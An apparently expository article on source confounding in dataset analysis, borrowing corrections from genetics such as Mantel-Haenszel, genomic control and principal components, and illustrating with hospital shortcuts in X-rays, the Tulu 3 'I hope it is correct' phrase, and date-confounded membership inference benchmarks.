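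Another option is to divide the data into batches and use each batch only once, as DISCO does with its queries. The analyst can then combine e-values across batches and choose what to test next after each batch. This works well for common features but poorly for rare ones. "Nobody" occurred 52 times in the SNLI counts of Poliak and colleagues, so each of 20 batches would contain it only two or three times.

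## Confounding by data source and how to correct for it

Suppose a geneticist in San Francisco searched for genes that affect people's ability to eat with chopsticks. Any genetic variant more common among residents of Asian ancestry would be associated with the ability, even though people learn to use chopsticks from their families and friends. Geneticists have told this story since at least 1994, and *Harnessing population diversity* (2024) repeats it as a warning to neuroscientists who work with large collections of brain scans.

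In studies of the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of type 2 diabetes, one genetic variant seemed to protect against the disease. But the variant was more common among Europeans, so the Pima who carried it tended to have more European ancestors, and those who did had a lower risk of diabetes. Geneticists call this problem population stratification. The equivalent in a dataset is source confounding, in which two properties are associated because both vary between sources.

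### Two unrelated properties in two sources

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 documents from source A and 1,000 from source B. In source A, 80% of documents contain a certain feature and 80% have a positive label. The two are independent, so 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of documents have both. In source B, each figure is 20%, and 4% of documents have both.

| | Feature and label | Feature only | Label only | Neither | Odds ratio |
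|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 640 | 160 | 160 | 40 | 1 |
| Source B | 40 | 160 | 160 | 640 | 1 |
| Both sources | 680 | 320 | 320 | 680 | 4.5 |

The combined table has a chi-squared of 259. For a 2×2 table, chi-squared is the square of z, so z is about 16 and the p-value is about 10⁻⁵⁸. The feature would pass a Bonferroni correction for any number of tests a screen is likely to run.

The size of this effect follows from a simple formula. If a fraction π of the documents come from source A, and f and l are the shares of documents with the feature and the label, the difference between sources contributes a covariance of

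π(1 − π)(f_A − f_B)(l_A − l_B).

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. The formula shows that confounding requires both properties to differ between the sources. If half of the documents in each source had a positive label, there would be no confounding, however much the feature varied. Small differences can be enough in a large dataset. With shares of 55% in source A and 45% in source B for both properties, the combined odds ratio would be only 1.04, but a million documents would give a chi-squared of about 100.

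The usual remedy for a table like this is the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, which two statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute published in 1959. It compares documents only with others from the same source. For source i, let a_i be the number of documents with both properties, b_i the number with only the feature, c_i the number with only the label, d_i the number with neither, and n_i the total. The estimate is

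OR_MH = Σ(a_i d_i / n_i) / Σ(b_i c_i / n_i).

Source A contributes 640 × 40 / 1,000 = 25.6 to the top of the fraction and 160 × 160 / 1,000 = 25.6 to the bottom. Source B contributes the same amounts, so the estimate is 51.2/51.2 = 1.

The Mantel-Haenszel estimate preserves any association that exists within the sources. Suppose 20 more documents in each source had both the feature and the label, while the total number with each stayed the same. The counts for source A would be 660, 140, 140 and 60, and both sources would have an odds ratio of about 2.0. The combined table would give 6.6, but the Mantel-Haenszel estimate would be (39.6 + 39.6)/(19.6 + 19.6), or 2.0. The accompanying test would give a z of 5.6, so the feature would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words.

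Because the estimate is a weighted average over sources, opposite associations can cancel. A word that is a compliment on one website and an insult on another could have an estimate close to 1. A screen should therefore also report separate odds ratios for the largest sources.

### Source confounding in the Pile

The feature-feature screen of Jiang and colleagues produced two clear examples of source confounding. In 5,000 texts from the Pile, latents for questions and answers co-occurred with latents for software, and latents for biography with latents for categories. Jiang and colleagues read the texts behind these pairs and found that the software questions were discussions in the style of StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and the biographies were Wikipedia articles with category tags. StackExchange and Wikipedia are major sources of the Pile.

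One source can easily produce such a pair. Suppose 500 of 5,000 documents come from a programming forum, and all 500 are about software and contain a question and an answer. Among the other 4,500, each property occurs in 2% of documents, independently of the other. Each property is present in 590 documents, and about 502 documents have both. The NPMI across all 5,000 documents is 0.86, well above the cut-off of 0.6 that Jiang and colleagues used, but it is 0 among the other 4,500.

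These associations are real features of the Pile, and a language model trained on it could learn them. But the screen alone can't show that they reflect the choice of websites rather than a general tendency of people to write about software in questions and answers. Reading the texts to find this out works well for two pairs of latents but is impractical for thousands. The Pile records which component dataset each document came from, so a program could repeat the calculation within each component.

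### Genomic control

Geneticists often have no exact record of ancestry, so they developed several corrections that infer it, or its effects, from the genetic data. The simplest is genomic control, which Devlin and Roeder proposed in *Genomic Control for Association Studies* (1999), before large scans were possible. It relies on most variants having no association with the trait. If the study participants are independent, the median chi-squared across all variants should then be about 0.455. The inflation factor, λ, is the observed median divided by 0.455. Genomic control divides every variant's chi-squared by λ before testing it.

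Devlin and Roeder worried about unnoticed family relationships as well as ancestry. People with the same genetic disease are more likely to be distant relatives, so their genes are not independent. Even a correlation of 0.001 between the variants of different patients gives a λ of 2 in a study with 1,000 patients and 1,000 healthy people, and a λ of 3 if both groups double in size. In one of their simulations, 10 of 100,000 variants affected a disease, and the patients were related to each other about as closely as second or third cousins. An ordinary test with a Bonferroni correction found all 10, along with an average of 14,125 false positives. A Bayesian version of genomic control found, on average, 5.3 of the 10 and 0.3 false positives.

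Genomic control is easy to apply to a text screen because the median chi-squared across the vocabulary takes no extra work to calculate. It is almost the same as Efron's empirical null with the centre fixed at zero, since dividing chi-squared by λ means dividing z by √λ. It also corrects, on average, for near-duplicate documents, which are analogous to distant relatives in a genetic study.

Genomic control is less suitable for differences between sources, because it makes the same correction for every feature. Suppose λ is 3 in a dataset that includes the two sources above. The chi-squared of the confounded feature falls from 259 to 86, which is still a z of 9.3. A word that is equally common in both sources and genuinely associated with the label might have a chi-squared of 30. This falls to 10, or a z of 3.2, and the word no longer passes a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 tests. Devlin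 and Roeder argued that λ would be roughly constant for genetic variants unless natural selection had acted strongly on some of them in particular populations. There is no similar reason to expect a constant λ in text, where a website's copyright notice may appear on all of its pages and nowhere else, while the word "because" is about equally common everywhere.

### Inflation without confounding

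A large λ is not evidence of confounding by itself, because many small, genuine associations also raise it. If a feature has a correlation of φ with the label in n documents, its chi-squared averages about 1 + nφ². When the correlations of different features are scattered around zero in a normal distribution, λ is therefore

λ ≈ 1 + n × (average φ²).

The formula gives the same λ whatever causes the correlations. With an average φ² of 0.0001, λ is 3 for 20,000 documents and 21 for 200,000. The correlations could arise because the documents came from websites that differ in vocabulary and in their share of positive labels. They could also arise within one website, because people who liked a film write about slightly different things from people who did not.

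Geneticists face this ambiguity with traits such as height, which thousands of variants affect slightly. Both theory and data indicate that λ should be well above 1 for such traits in a large study, even with no population stratification. *Correcting for Genomic Inflation Leads to Loss of Power* (2025) found that λ rose roughly in line with the effective sample size across three large meta-analyses. Dividing by λ in such cases weakens the evidence for real effects, and does so more in larger studies.

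A researcher who knows the source of each document can estimate how much of the inflation comes from differences between sources by calculating λ twice, once with ordinary tests and once with tests that compare documents only within sources. If λ falls from 21 to 3, these differences account for most of the inflation. If it stays near 21, they account for very little, although unrecorded sources may still matter.

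### Principal components

Principal component analysis summarises a large table of data with a few new variables, each of which captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. In genetic data from Europe, for example, one component might run from north-west to south-east. Price, Patterson and colleagues (2006), in *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies*, used these components to correct each variant by a different amount:

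1. They calculated the main components from all the variants, without using the trait.
2. For each variant, they used regression to subtract the part of the variant that the components could predict. They did the same for the trait.
3. They tested whether what remained of the variant was associated with what remained of the trait.

They compared this method with genomic control in simulated studies of 500 patients and 500 healthy people from two populations. The first population supplied 60% of the patients and 40% of the healthy people. The table shows how often each method reported a variant at a significance level of 0.01%.

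| Type of variant | No correction | Genomic control | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, typical difference between populations | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| No effect, frequencies of 80% and 20% | 85% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Multiplies risk by 1.5 | 51% | 30% | 49% |

Genomic control worked for typical variants but failed to correct half of the strongly confounded ones, and it missed many variants with real effects. Correcting with principal components avoided both problems.

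Price and colleagues also searched 488 Americans of European descent for variants associated with the ability to digest milk as an adult, which is more common in northern Europe. Apart from variants on the same chromosome as the gene responsible, four showed a significant association. One of the four remained significant after genomic control, with an inflation factor of 1.43, and none did after correction for principal components.

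The method needs enough variants to identify the populations. In the simulations, about 5,000 were sufficient for populations as different as two distant European ones, but populations with a tenth of that difference required 100,000. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, found that two populations are practically impossible to separate below a certain degree of difference, which depends on the amount of data, and easy to separate slightly above it. Two websites with nearly the same style might likewise have no visible effect on the components of a small dataset, but the difference between them can still confound a test.

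### Mixed models

A few components can represent a few large groups, but a population also contains many families and villages. A mixed model accounts for all degrees of similarity at once. It describes the trait as

y = βx + u + ε,

where x is the variant being tested, β is its effect, and ε is noise that is independent for each person. The term u is also random, but its correlation between any two people depends on how similar their whole genomes are. The model therefore expects relatives to have similar traits, and it needs stronger evidence before it assigns that similarity to one variant.

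For text, one could calculate the similarity between documents from their words or latents and use it in the same way. A hundred near-identical product descriptions with the same label would then count for little more than one. This has an advantage over adjusting for recorded sources, because near-duplicates often appear in more than one source. The main difficulty is that similarity between texts mostly reflects topic, and topic may be part of what the label is meant to measure. In a dataset for recognising medical questions, for instance, a mixed model could treat much of the difference between medical and other questions as confounding.

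### LD score regression

Linkage disequilibrium (LD) is the tendency of nearby variants to occur together. A variant's LD score is the sum of its squared correlations with the variants around it. Variants with high scores are correlated with more of the genome, so they are more likely to be near a variant that affects the trait. If many variants have small effects, chi-squared should rise with the LD score. Population stratification should affect variants with high and low scores about equally.

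Bulik-Sullivan, Loh and colleagues (2015), in *LD Score Regression Distinguishes Confounding from Polygenicity in Genome-Wide Association Studies*, expressed this as

E[χ²] = (Nh²/M)ℓ + Na + 1,

where N is the number of people, M is the number of variants, h² is the share of variation in the trait that the variants explain, ℓ is the LD score, and a is the amount of confounding. If one plots chi-squared against ℓ and fits a straight line, the slope reflects real effects, and the intercept is 1 plus the confounding.

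λ was 1.32 both in a simulation with only stratification and in one with only real effects, but the intercept was 1.30 in the first and 1.006 in the second. In a schizophrenia scan of about 70,000 Europeans, the average chi-squared was 1.613 and the intercept was 1.070, which suggests that confounding caused at most about 11% of the inflation.

There is no obvious way to transfer this method to text. One could score each word by its correlations with other words, but the highest-scoring words would often be specific to one topic or website. Those words are also the most exposed to source confounding, so confounding would increase the slope as well as the intercept. The method works in genetics only because correlations between neighbouring variants have a different cause from stratification, and even there the separation is imperfect, as studies of height later showed.

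### The height studies

From 2012 onwards, several groups reported that natural selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. They used polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, each weighted by its estimated effect on height. Average scores rose from south to north more steeply than random changes in the population could explain. Most of the estimated effects came from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies covering 253,288 people. Each study had corrected for principal components.

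Two teams repeated the analysis with effects estimated from about 337,000 people of British ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. In *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019) no longer found the gradient from south to north. In *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) found that the differences between populations shrank greatly. Sohail's team also repeated a test of whether variants that increase height had recently become more common in Britain. The rank correlation was 0.078 (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵) with the GIANT estimates, but only 0.009 in size (p = 0.077) with the UK Biobank estimates.

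The GIANT estimates were mostly right. When Berg and colleagues compared about 1,650 variants, the effects in GIANT explained 78% of the variation in the UK Biobank effects. The disagreements were small, but variants that were more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have a more positive effect on height in GIANT than in UK Biobank, probably because northern Europeans in GIANT's samples were taller for reasons that the correction had not fully accounted for. This pattern explained only 6% of the variation in the disagreements.

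Such a small bias matters because a polygenic score is a sum. Random errors in 1,700 effects partly cancel, so their total is only about √1,700, or 41, times a typical error. Errors that all favour northern populations add up to 1,700 times their average. A shared bias about one fortieth the size of a typical random error can therefore affect the score as much as all the random errors together.

The UK Biobank sample was more reliable mainly because its participants had similar ancestry, rather than because of better adjustment. The apparent selection was still absent when Berg and colleagues analysed the British participants without any correction for ancestry. Some signs of stratification returned when they used a broader sample of 459,000 Europeans and a mixed model. They also found that differences in variant frequency between populations increased with the LD score, contrary to an assumption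 of LD score regression.

A study of siblings had appeared to confirm the original gradient, but a software bug had left the effects of ancestry in its published estimates. Later sibling data suggest some selection after all. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) reports a rank correlation of 0.012 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.020), less than a sixth of the value from GIANT.

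In a dataset screen, confounding by data source is most dangerous when many weak associations are added up, for example to score how biased a dataset is or to compare two datasets. Strong individual associations are safer. Sohail and colleagues found that results based only on variants passing the strict genome-wide threshold were fairly consistent between GIANT and the UK Biobank.

### Testing within recorded sources

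People who build datasets can often record where each example came from, which is much better than inferring it. They can then run the Mantel-Haenszel test on every feature, or on every pair of features by putting the second feature in place of the label. This takes little extra computing, because the program only has to count each source separately and add the results.

Permutation within sources is a more flexible alternative. The program shuffles the labels separately within source A and source B. In the two-source example, the number of documents with both properties averages 680 under this shuffling, with a standard deviation of about 7. The observed number is 680, so there is no sign of an association. Shuffling labels across the whole dataset would give an average of 500 and a standard deviation of about 11, which would make 680 look extraordinary. If labels also cluster by prompt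 or author, the program should shuffle the labels of each prompt or author as a block, but only within their source.

Logistic regression with a separate term for each source gives answers similar to the Mantel-Haenszel estimate when the sources are large, and it can also adjust for other properties, such as length. It is unreliable when there are many tiny sources. If each annotator labelled only two examples, for instance, it tends to estimate the square of the true odds ratio, so 2 becomes 4. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate does not have this problem.

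These methods all assume that documents in different sources are independent. A news agency's story may appear on 50 newspaper websites, and a test within sources would count it as 50 separate pieces of evidence. Geneticists have a similar problem when relatives take part in different studies. *Genetic association meta-analysis is susceptible to confounding by between-study cryptic relatedness* (2026) demonstrated this with 914 people from a family study. Analysing men and women separately and then combining the results gave a λ above 1.05 for 20 of 21 traits, while a joint analysis kept λ between 0.95 and 1.05 for all 21. In a text dataset, one should remove copies across the whole collection before dividing it by source.

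Adjustment also has a cost, since it can hide a real artifact if the difference between sources is itself the problem.

### Incomplete and coarse records

Records of sources are often incomplete. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of AI training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting websites gave no licence for over 70% of them. The audit examined whole datasets, but a screen requires a source for every example. Someone who merges collections can easily lose this information, even if the original collections had it.

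A source record can also be too coarse. The label "web crawl" groups millions of websites with different topics and styles as one source. If both sources in the example carried that label, the Mantel-Haenszel estimate would equal the combined odds ratio of 4.5.

Even modest error rates in the source records substantially weaken the correction. Suppose the records assign 10% of the documents from each source to the other source. The documents recorded under source A would then include 580 with both the feature and the label, 160 with only the feature, 160 with only the label, and 100 with neither. Their odds ratio would be 2.3, and so would the Mantel-Haenszel estimate for the whole dataset. The z-score would be about 7.5, so the feature would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 1.9 billion tests. Correcting with records that are 90% accurate would therefore remove less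 than half of the confounding, measured by the logarithm of the odds ratio.

Dividing the data more finely reduces this problem but leaves fewer comparisons, and if every document had its own source, there would be none. For web text, a sensible compromise is to treat each website as a source and group websites that supply only a few documents by type, such as local newspapers. If an association steadily weakens as the divisions get finer, it probably comes from differences between sources that the coarser divisions missed.

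### Embedding components and clusters

When there are no source records, the nearest equivalent of genetic principal components is components from text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each document's content. One can subtract what the components predict from both the feature and the label, then test what remains. One can also cluster the documents and treat each cluster as a source. Geneticists have tried clustering people, but Price and colleagues noted that the assignments depended heavily on the number of clusters, which is hard to choose.

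Clusters based on embeddings may separate documents by topic rather than by source. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems using ordinary embeddings, and the clusters separated problems about time, money and counting objects. Embeddings with an instruction to focus on the style of reasoning gave much the same groups. The clusters separated solutions by style only when they were based on SAE latents related to reasoning. For example, solutions that used "first" and "then" were separated from those that used "so" and "since". If two annotators wrote about the same topics in different styles, clusters based on ordinary embeddings would probably mix their work. Even clusters that matched the true sources for 90% of documents would leave much of the confounding, by the calculation above.

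Adjusting for an embedding can also remove a genuine association, because the embedding contains information about the feature under test. This is a minor concern in genetics, where each variant is one of hundreds of thousands. When Price and colleagues recalculated their components without the variants of interest and their neighbours, the results hardly changed. In text, however, a single property such as language or politeness can dominate a component. It would help to calculate the components from SAE latents instead, leaving out the latent under test and any others that mostly occur in the same documents. The components would then have to be recalculated for each test, which would make a large screen much slower.

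Embedding adjustments therefore work best as a check. An association that survives several reasonable versions of the adjustment is less likely to come from the source, but one that disappears could be confounded or overcorrected. To tell these apart, someone could trace the sources of a few hundred documents by hand and see whether the components or clusters match those sources.

### Sources with only one label

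Some sources contain only one label. In a dataset for detecting machine-written essays, the human essays might all come from a student website and the others from one language model. Any difference between the two sources will then be associated with the label, even a trivial one such as the type of quotation mark. No source contains both kinds of essay, so both sums in the Mantel-Haenszel estimate are zero and the result is undefined.

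If only some sources have this problem, they drop out of the comparison. Price and colleagues simulated a study in which half of the 500 patients came from a population that supplied no healthy people. Correcting for principal components detected 27% of the variants that affected the disease, compared with 49% in the study with better-matched groups. Discarding the 250 unmatched patients would have given the same 27%. Genomic control detected only 3%, and it falsely linked to the disease every variant whose frequency was 80% in one population and 20% in the other.

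More data from the same sources would not supply the missing comparison. The essay dataset would need human and machine-written essays on the same prompts, ideally from several websites and several models. Tabulating labels by source is a useful first step in any screen because it shows how many documents can contribute to a comparison.

### Associations that filtering creates

Filtering can also create an association between two properties of documents. Developers of language models usually filter their training data, often with a program that scores each document for quality. Suppose the original collection has 4,000 documents. Half use formal language, and half of each group cite sources, so the two properties are independent. The filter favours both, which can make them associated among the documents it keeps.

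| Type of document | Before filtering | Share kept | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, with citations | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Formal, without citations | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Informal, with citations | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Informal, without citations | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

The odds ratio after filtering is (900 × 100)/(600 × 600), or 0.25. Among the remaining documents, formal ones are less likely to contain citations, because an informal document usually needed citations to pass the filter. In general, filtering multiplies the original odds ratio by

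(s₁₁ × s₀₀)/(s₁₀ × s₀₁),

where each s is the share of documents the filter keeps, and the two digits show whether a document has each property. The factor is 1 if the properties affect the chance of passing independently, for example with shares of 80%, 40%, 40% and 20%. In the rejection-sampling model of Gardner and colleagues, a person discards a share r of negative reviews that contain a certain word, so the factor is 1/(1 − r).

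Stratifying by source does not remove this kind of association, because the same filter usually operates on every source. Stratifying can even create an association if the source depends on both properties. Suppose a website's moderators choose texts from the original collection at the rates in the table, and a second website takes the rest. The odds ratio would be 1 in the full collection, 0.25 on the first website and 0.56 on the second. Adjusting for the source is appropriate when the source influences what people write or how they label it, but it can mislead when somebody has assigned finished texts to a source based on their content.

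The most reliable check is to keep a random sample of the rejected documents and run the screen on them too. If the filter's keeping rates are available, another option is to weight each remaining document by 1 divided by its chance of being kept. Each of the 900 formal documents with citations would count as 1.11 documents, and each of the 100 informal ones without citations would count as 10, which brings the odds ratio back to 1. Weighting fails if the filter removes every document of one type, because none of that type remain to be weighted.

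## When the data source is itself the artifact

Corrections for source confounding treat differences between sources as a nuisance, which is appropriate when a researcher wants to know whether a word and a label go together on any given website. But a model trained on the data can learn to recognise the sources and predict whichever label is most common in each. If the researcher wants to know what a model will learn, the difference between sources is the artifact, and adjusting for source hides it.

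### Hospitals in medical images

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.86. (The AUC is the probability that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it, counting ties as half, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network could also distinguish the two hospitals' images almost perfectly. The pneumonia detector had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from a third.

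Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 with networks for detecting COVID-19. Some datasets took the X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and the other X-rays from another. Networks trained on these datasets were nearly perfect on new images from the same collections but performed much worse on images from other hospitals.

A screen that compared X-rays only within each hospital would find no association between pneumonia and a marker that a hospital puts on all its images. That result would be correct about pneumonia, but it would not show what a network could learn from the marker.

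Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately made the hospital a shortcut to the diagnosis. They took 1,000 microscope images from two hospitals in Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting breast cancer that has spread. Hospital A supplied 98% of the healthy images, and hospital B supplied 98% of the cancerous ones. Hospital A's images were pinker and hospital B's more purple. A network trained on most of these images classified 99% of the remaining ones correctly. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of hospital and diagnosis, it got only 55% right, and 9% for the worst combination.

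Delzer and Bender then tried to recover the hospitals with an automated search, which groups images by the parts that most influenced the network's decisions. A few images from hospital A had a black bar across them, and all of these happened to be healthy. The bar stood out so much that the search grouped images by it and missed the difference in colour.

Suppose ten images had a bar. Half of all the images were healthy, so ten random images would all be healthy about 1 time in 1,000, and finding that all ten were healthy would look like good evidence of an association. But 98% of the images from hospital A were healthy, so ten random images from that hospital would all be healthy about 82% of the time. Adjusting for hospital would therefore have correctly ruled out the bar, but it would also have ruled out the colour, which Delzer and Bender were looking for.

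The same thing could happen with skin images if only some clinics used certain equipment. In the ISIC collection, coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside benign lesions. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, trained a model to describe images without using diagnoses, and its descriptions included "green circular patch". They used these descriptions to remove images with patches, although they needed some patch labels to choose which descriptions to filter on. Before filtering, adding a patch to a correctly classified malignant image made the classifier misclassify it 74.9% of the time. After filtering and retraining, this fell to 59.9%. The filter had missed about a sixth of the images with patches, which may be one reason the error rate remained high.

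### Three causal diagrams

A causal diagram uses arrows to show what influences what. A source can play at least three roles in one.

| Role of the source | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance | feature ← source → label | One website has more exclamation marks and more positive reviews |
| Shortcut | feature ← source → label, with feature → model's prediction | A hospital's marker reveals where an X-ray came from, and the model predicts pneumonia |
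| Origin of a feature that affects the label | source → feature → label | A website adds warning notices to comments, and the notices influence annotators |

The first two diagrams have the same arrows between source, feature and label. Both can produce identical tables of counts, so no test on the data alone can distinguish them. They differ in whether a model uses the feature to infer the source.

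The third diagram is different because the feature itself affects the label. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 comments from each of two websites. The first website puts a warning notice on 990 of its comments, and the second on 10. Annotators mark 80% of the comments with a notice as toxic, and 20% of those without one. The odds ratio between notice and label is 16 both on each website and overall, so adjusting for the website does not change the estimate. But the adjustment discards most of the evidence, because few comments on the first website lack a notice and few on the second have one. The z-score falls from about 27 to about 6.6, just below the threshold for a Bonferroni correction over 1.9 billion pairs. If the first website put a notice on every comment and the second on none, the adjusted odds ratio could not be estimated, because neither website would have comments both with and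 without a notice.

Epidemiologists use the term over-adjustment for controlling for a variable that lies on the causal path they want to study. For example, 79% of the comments from the first website were marked toxic, compared with only 21% from the second. If an analyst studying this difference adjusted for the notice, the websites would look the same, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that the source made no difference.

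### "I hope it is correct"

The clearest example in text comes from the published training data of Tulu 3, which contains about 940,000 pairs of prompts and responses from many datasets. Jiang and colleagues ran their feature-feature screen on 10,000 of these pairs, looking for latents in the prompts that co-occurred with latents in the responses. They found that latents for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a system for typesetting formulas) in the prompts co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the responses. When they read the examples, they found mathematical problems whose solutions contained the sentence "I hope it is correct".

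The sentence came from the way the developers had generated the data. They instructed a language model to write a difficult problem about a given persona, with no more than two sub-problems, and *Tulu 3* (2024) reproduces this instruction. In a separate instruction for the solutions, they told the model to state its final answer and then add "I hope it is correct." The wording appears in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on another model from the same institute. Characters and two-part questions were associated with the stock phrase because both instructions belonged to the same process.

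In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found the pattern in over 100,000 training examples. When a prompt had parts numbered "1." and "2.", the response contained the phrase 93% of the time.

An adjusted screen could easily have missed this. Suppose a sample of 10,000 examples includes 1,100 of the generated mathematics problems. All 1,100 solutions contain the phrase, and 900 of the problems involve a character. Among the other 8,900 examples, 890 prompts involve a character and no response contains the phrase. The pooled odds ratio is (900 × 8,010)/(890 × 200), or about 41. But within each source the phrase is either always present or always absent, so the Mantel-Haenszel estimate is undefined and the screen would drop the pair.

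Jiang and colleagues tested whether Tulu 3 had learned the pattern by writing new prompts that varied in subject, number of parts and whether they involved a character. Tulu 3 used the phrase in response to prompts with several parts and a character, including some coding problems of intermediate difficulty, and used it less often for single-part questions without a character. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained differently from the same base model, never used it. The coding prompts did not come from the process that generated the mathematics problems, so Tulu 3 had learned to respond to features that process left in its problems, even when the subject was different.

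Murray and colleagues provided more direct evidence by retraining the model on different versions of the data. When they removed the phrase from all the responses, the model never used it. When they mixed examples with and without the phrase, how often the model used it varied with the mixture.

Finding such a phrase may not require a sparse autoencoder. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods gave similar results in searches for spurious correlations and faults in datasets. A list of the most repeated sentences in each component of the Tulu 3 data would probably have included this one.

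The phrase is harmless, but Murray and colleagues traced a similar association that made the model less accurate. In numinamath, a set of mathematics problems in the Tulu 3 data, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics datasets. Sympy, a Python package for algebra, appeared in 65% of numinamath's responses. Tulu 3 cannot run Python, so it sometimes invents the output of the sympy code it writes. Adding LaTeX to test questions without changing their meaning increased the use of sympy by 50% and lowered the model's accuracy. Even if LaTeX and sympy were unrelated within numinamath, a model could learn to connect them from the difference between numinamath and the other datasets.

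### Benchmarks for membership inference

A membership inference attack predicts whether a text was in a model's training data. To evaluate an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that were not (non-members). For large language models, they have often taken members from before the training cutoff and non-members from after it. The two groups then differ in age as well as membership.

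Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such benchmarks. For each, they built a "blind" classifier that used only the texts, not the model, and it beat the best published attack every time. The table shows the share of members that each method identified while wrongly flagging a fixed share of non-members (5% for WikiMIA and 1% for the others).

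| Benchmark | Best published attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Papers from all years against one later month | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Papers from two consecutive months | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg (books) | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The members in WikiMIA are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 identified 52.3% of the members. A classifier that counted words did better. For scientific papers, the years in the citations indicated how old each paper was.

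Attempts to match the two groups did not fully solve the problem. One benchmark used papers from February and March 2023, but the vocabulary changed even between those two months. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or a term from the template for a computer vision conference. The captions chosen for LAION-MI were hard to tell apart on average, but a few unusual ones could still be linked to their group, sometimes by a single Russian letter.

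Adjusting for the period would not fix a benchmark like WikiMIA, because no period contains both members and non-members. Das and colleagues recommended using models whose developers had split the data at random before training. A random split makes the two groups comparable, so an attack can succeed only by extracting information from the model.

When no random split exists, a blind baseline can at least measure the confounding. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses one to audit models that make predictions from tables of data. It repeats the audit on a model trained on different data, keeping the same datasets and membership labels. Since none of the supposed members were in that model's training data, any success must come from differences between the datasets. Only accuracy above this baseline counts as evidence of membership.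 This works best when the baseline is low, because even a perfect attack can add only five points if a blind classifier is already right 95% of the time.

### Classifiers that name the dataset

A model can use the source as a shortcut only if it can recognise the source. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to identify which of 12 image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, even though many of the datasets were supposed to represent the same visual world.

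Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the experiment in 2024 with three much larger and more varied collections. A modern neural network correctly identified the source collection for about 85% of new images, where guessing would give 33%. As a check, they drew three artificial "datasets" at random from a single collection. The network then did no better than chance on new images, so its earlier accuracy must have come from real differences between the collections.

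Text datasets are recognisable too. In 2024, Youssef Mansour and Reinhard Heckel found that classifiers could distinguish datasets that different teams had filtered from the same web crawl. A classifier trained on these datasets could also often identify which one a language model had been trained on from text the model generated. In 2025, Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a response, and it was right about 97% of the time, which matters for datasets that mix responses from several models.

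A model can use the data source as a shortcut only if the source is recognisable from the content and the prediction target differs between sources. A developer can check the first condition by training a classifier to predict the source from the content, and the second by measuring how well the source alone predicts the target. In the Camelyon17 experiment, guessing the diagnosis from the hospital would have been right 98% of the time.

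### The case for adjusting by default

Despite these cases, there are good reasons to adjust for source by default. One is that a search without the adjustment can return too many findings. If 5,000 latents are more common in one of two sources than in the other, they form about 12.5 million pairs, and with enough data almost all of them will have a significant association. Most will be as uninteresting as the link between biographies and category tags in Wikipedia. Someone reading such a long list could easily miss an association that reflects annotators' habits.

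Adjusted findings are also easier to interpret. If "not" is associated with contradiction within every crowdsourcing platform, the explanation cannot be that one platform had more negation and more contradictions. Choosing a default analysis in advance also removes a source of false findings, because an analyst who can report either the pooled or the adjusted result has two chances of getting a false positive.

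The best argument for adjusting for source is that a program can find source differences with far fewer tests by testing each feature against each source instead of against every other feature. With 61,521 latents and 20 sources, this takes about 1.2 million tests instead of 1.9 billion. In the Tulu 3 data, both the phrase and the characters would have ranked near the top of the features associated with the generated mathematics problems. A developer could then have asked whether a model might connect them.

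This argument is persuasive only if someone runs the second screen, because adjustment alone would remove the evidence of a source shortcut without replacing it. The second screen needs source records and does not show which of a source's many features a model will use. Adjustment is therefore a sensible default for ranking findings, but findings should not be deleted because of it.

### Reporting three associations

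The safest practice is to report the pooled, within-source and between-source associations side by side. For a feature F, a label Y and a source S, the covariances add up exactly:

Cov(F, Y) = E[Cov(F, Y | S)] + Cov(E[F | S], E[Y | S]).

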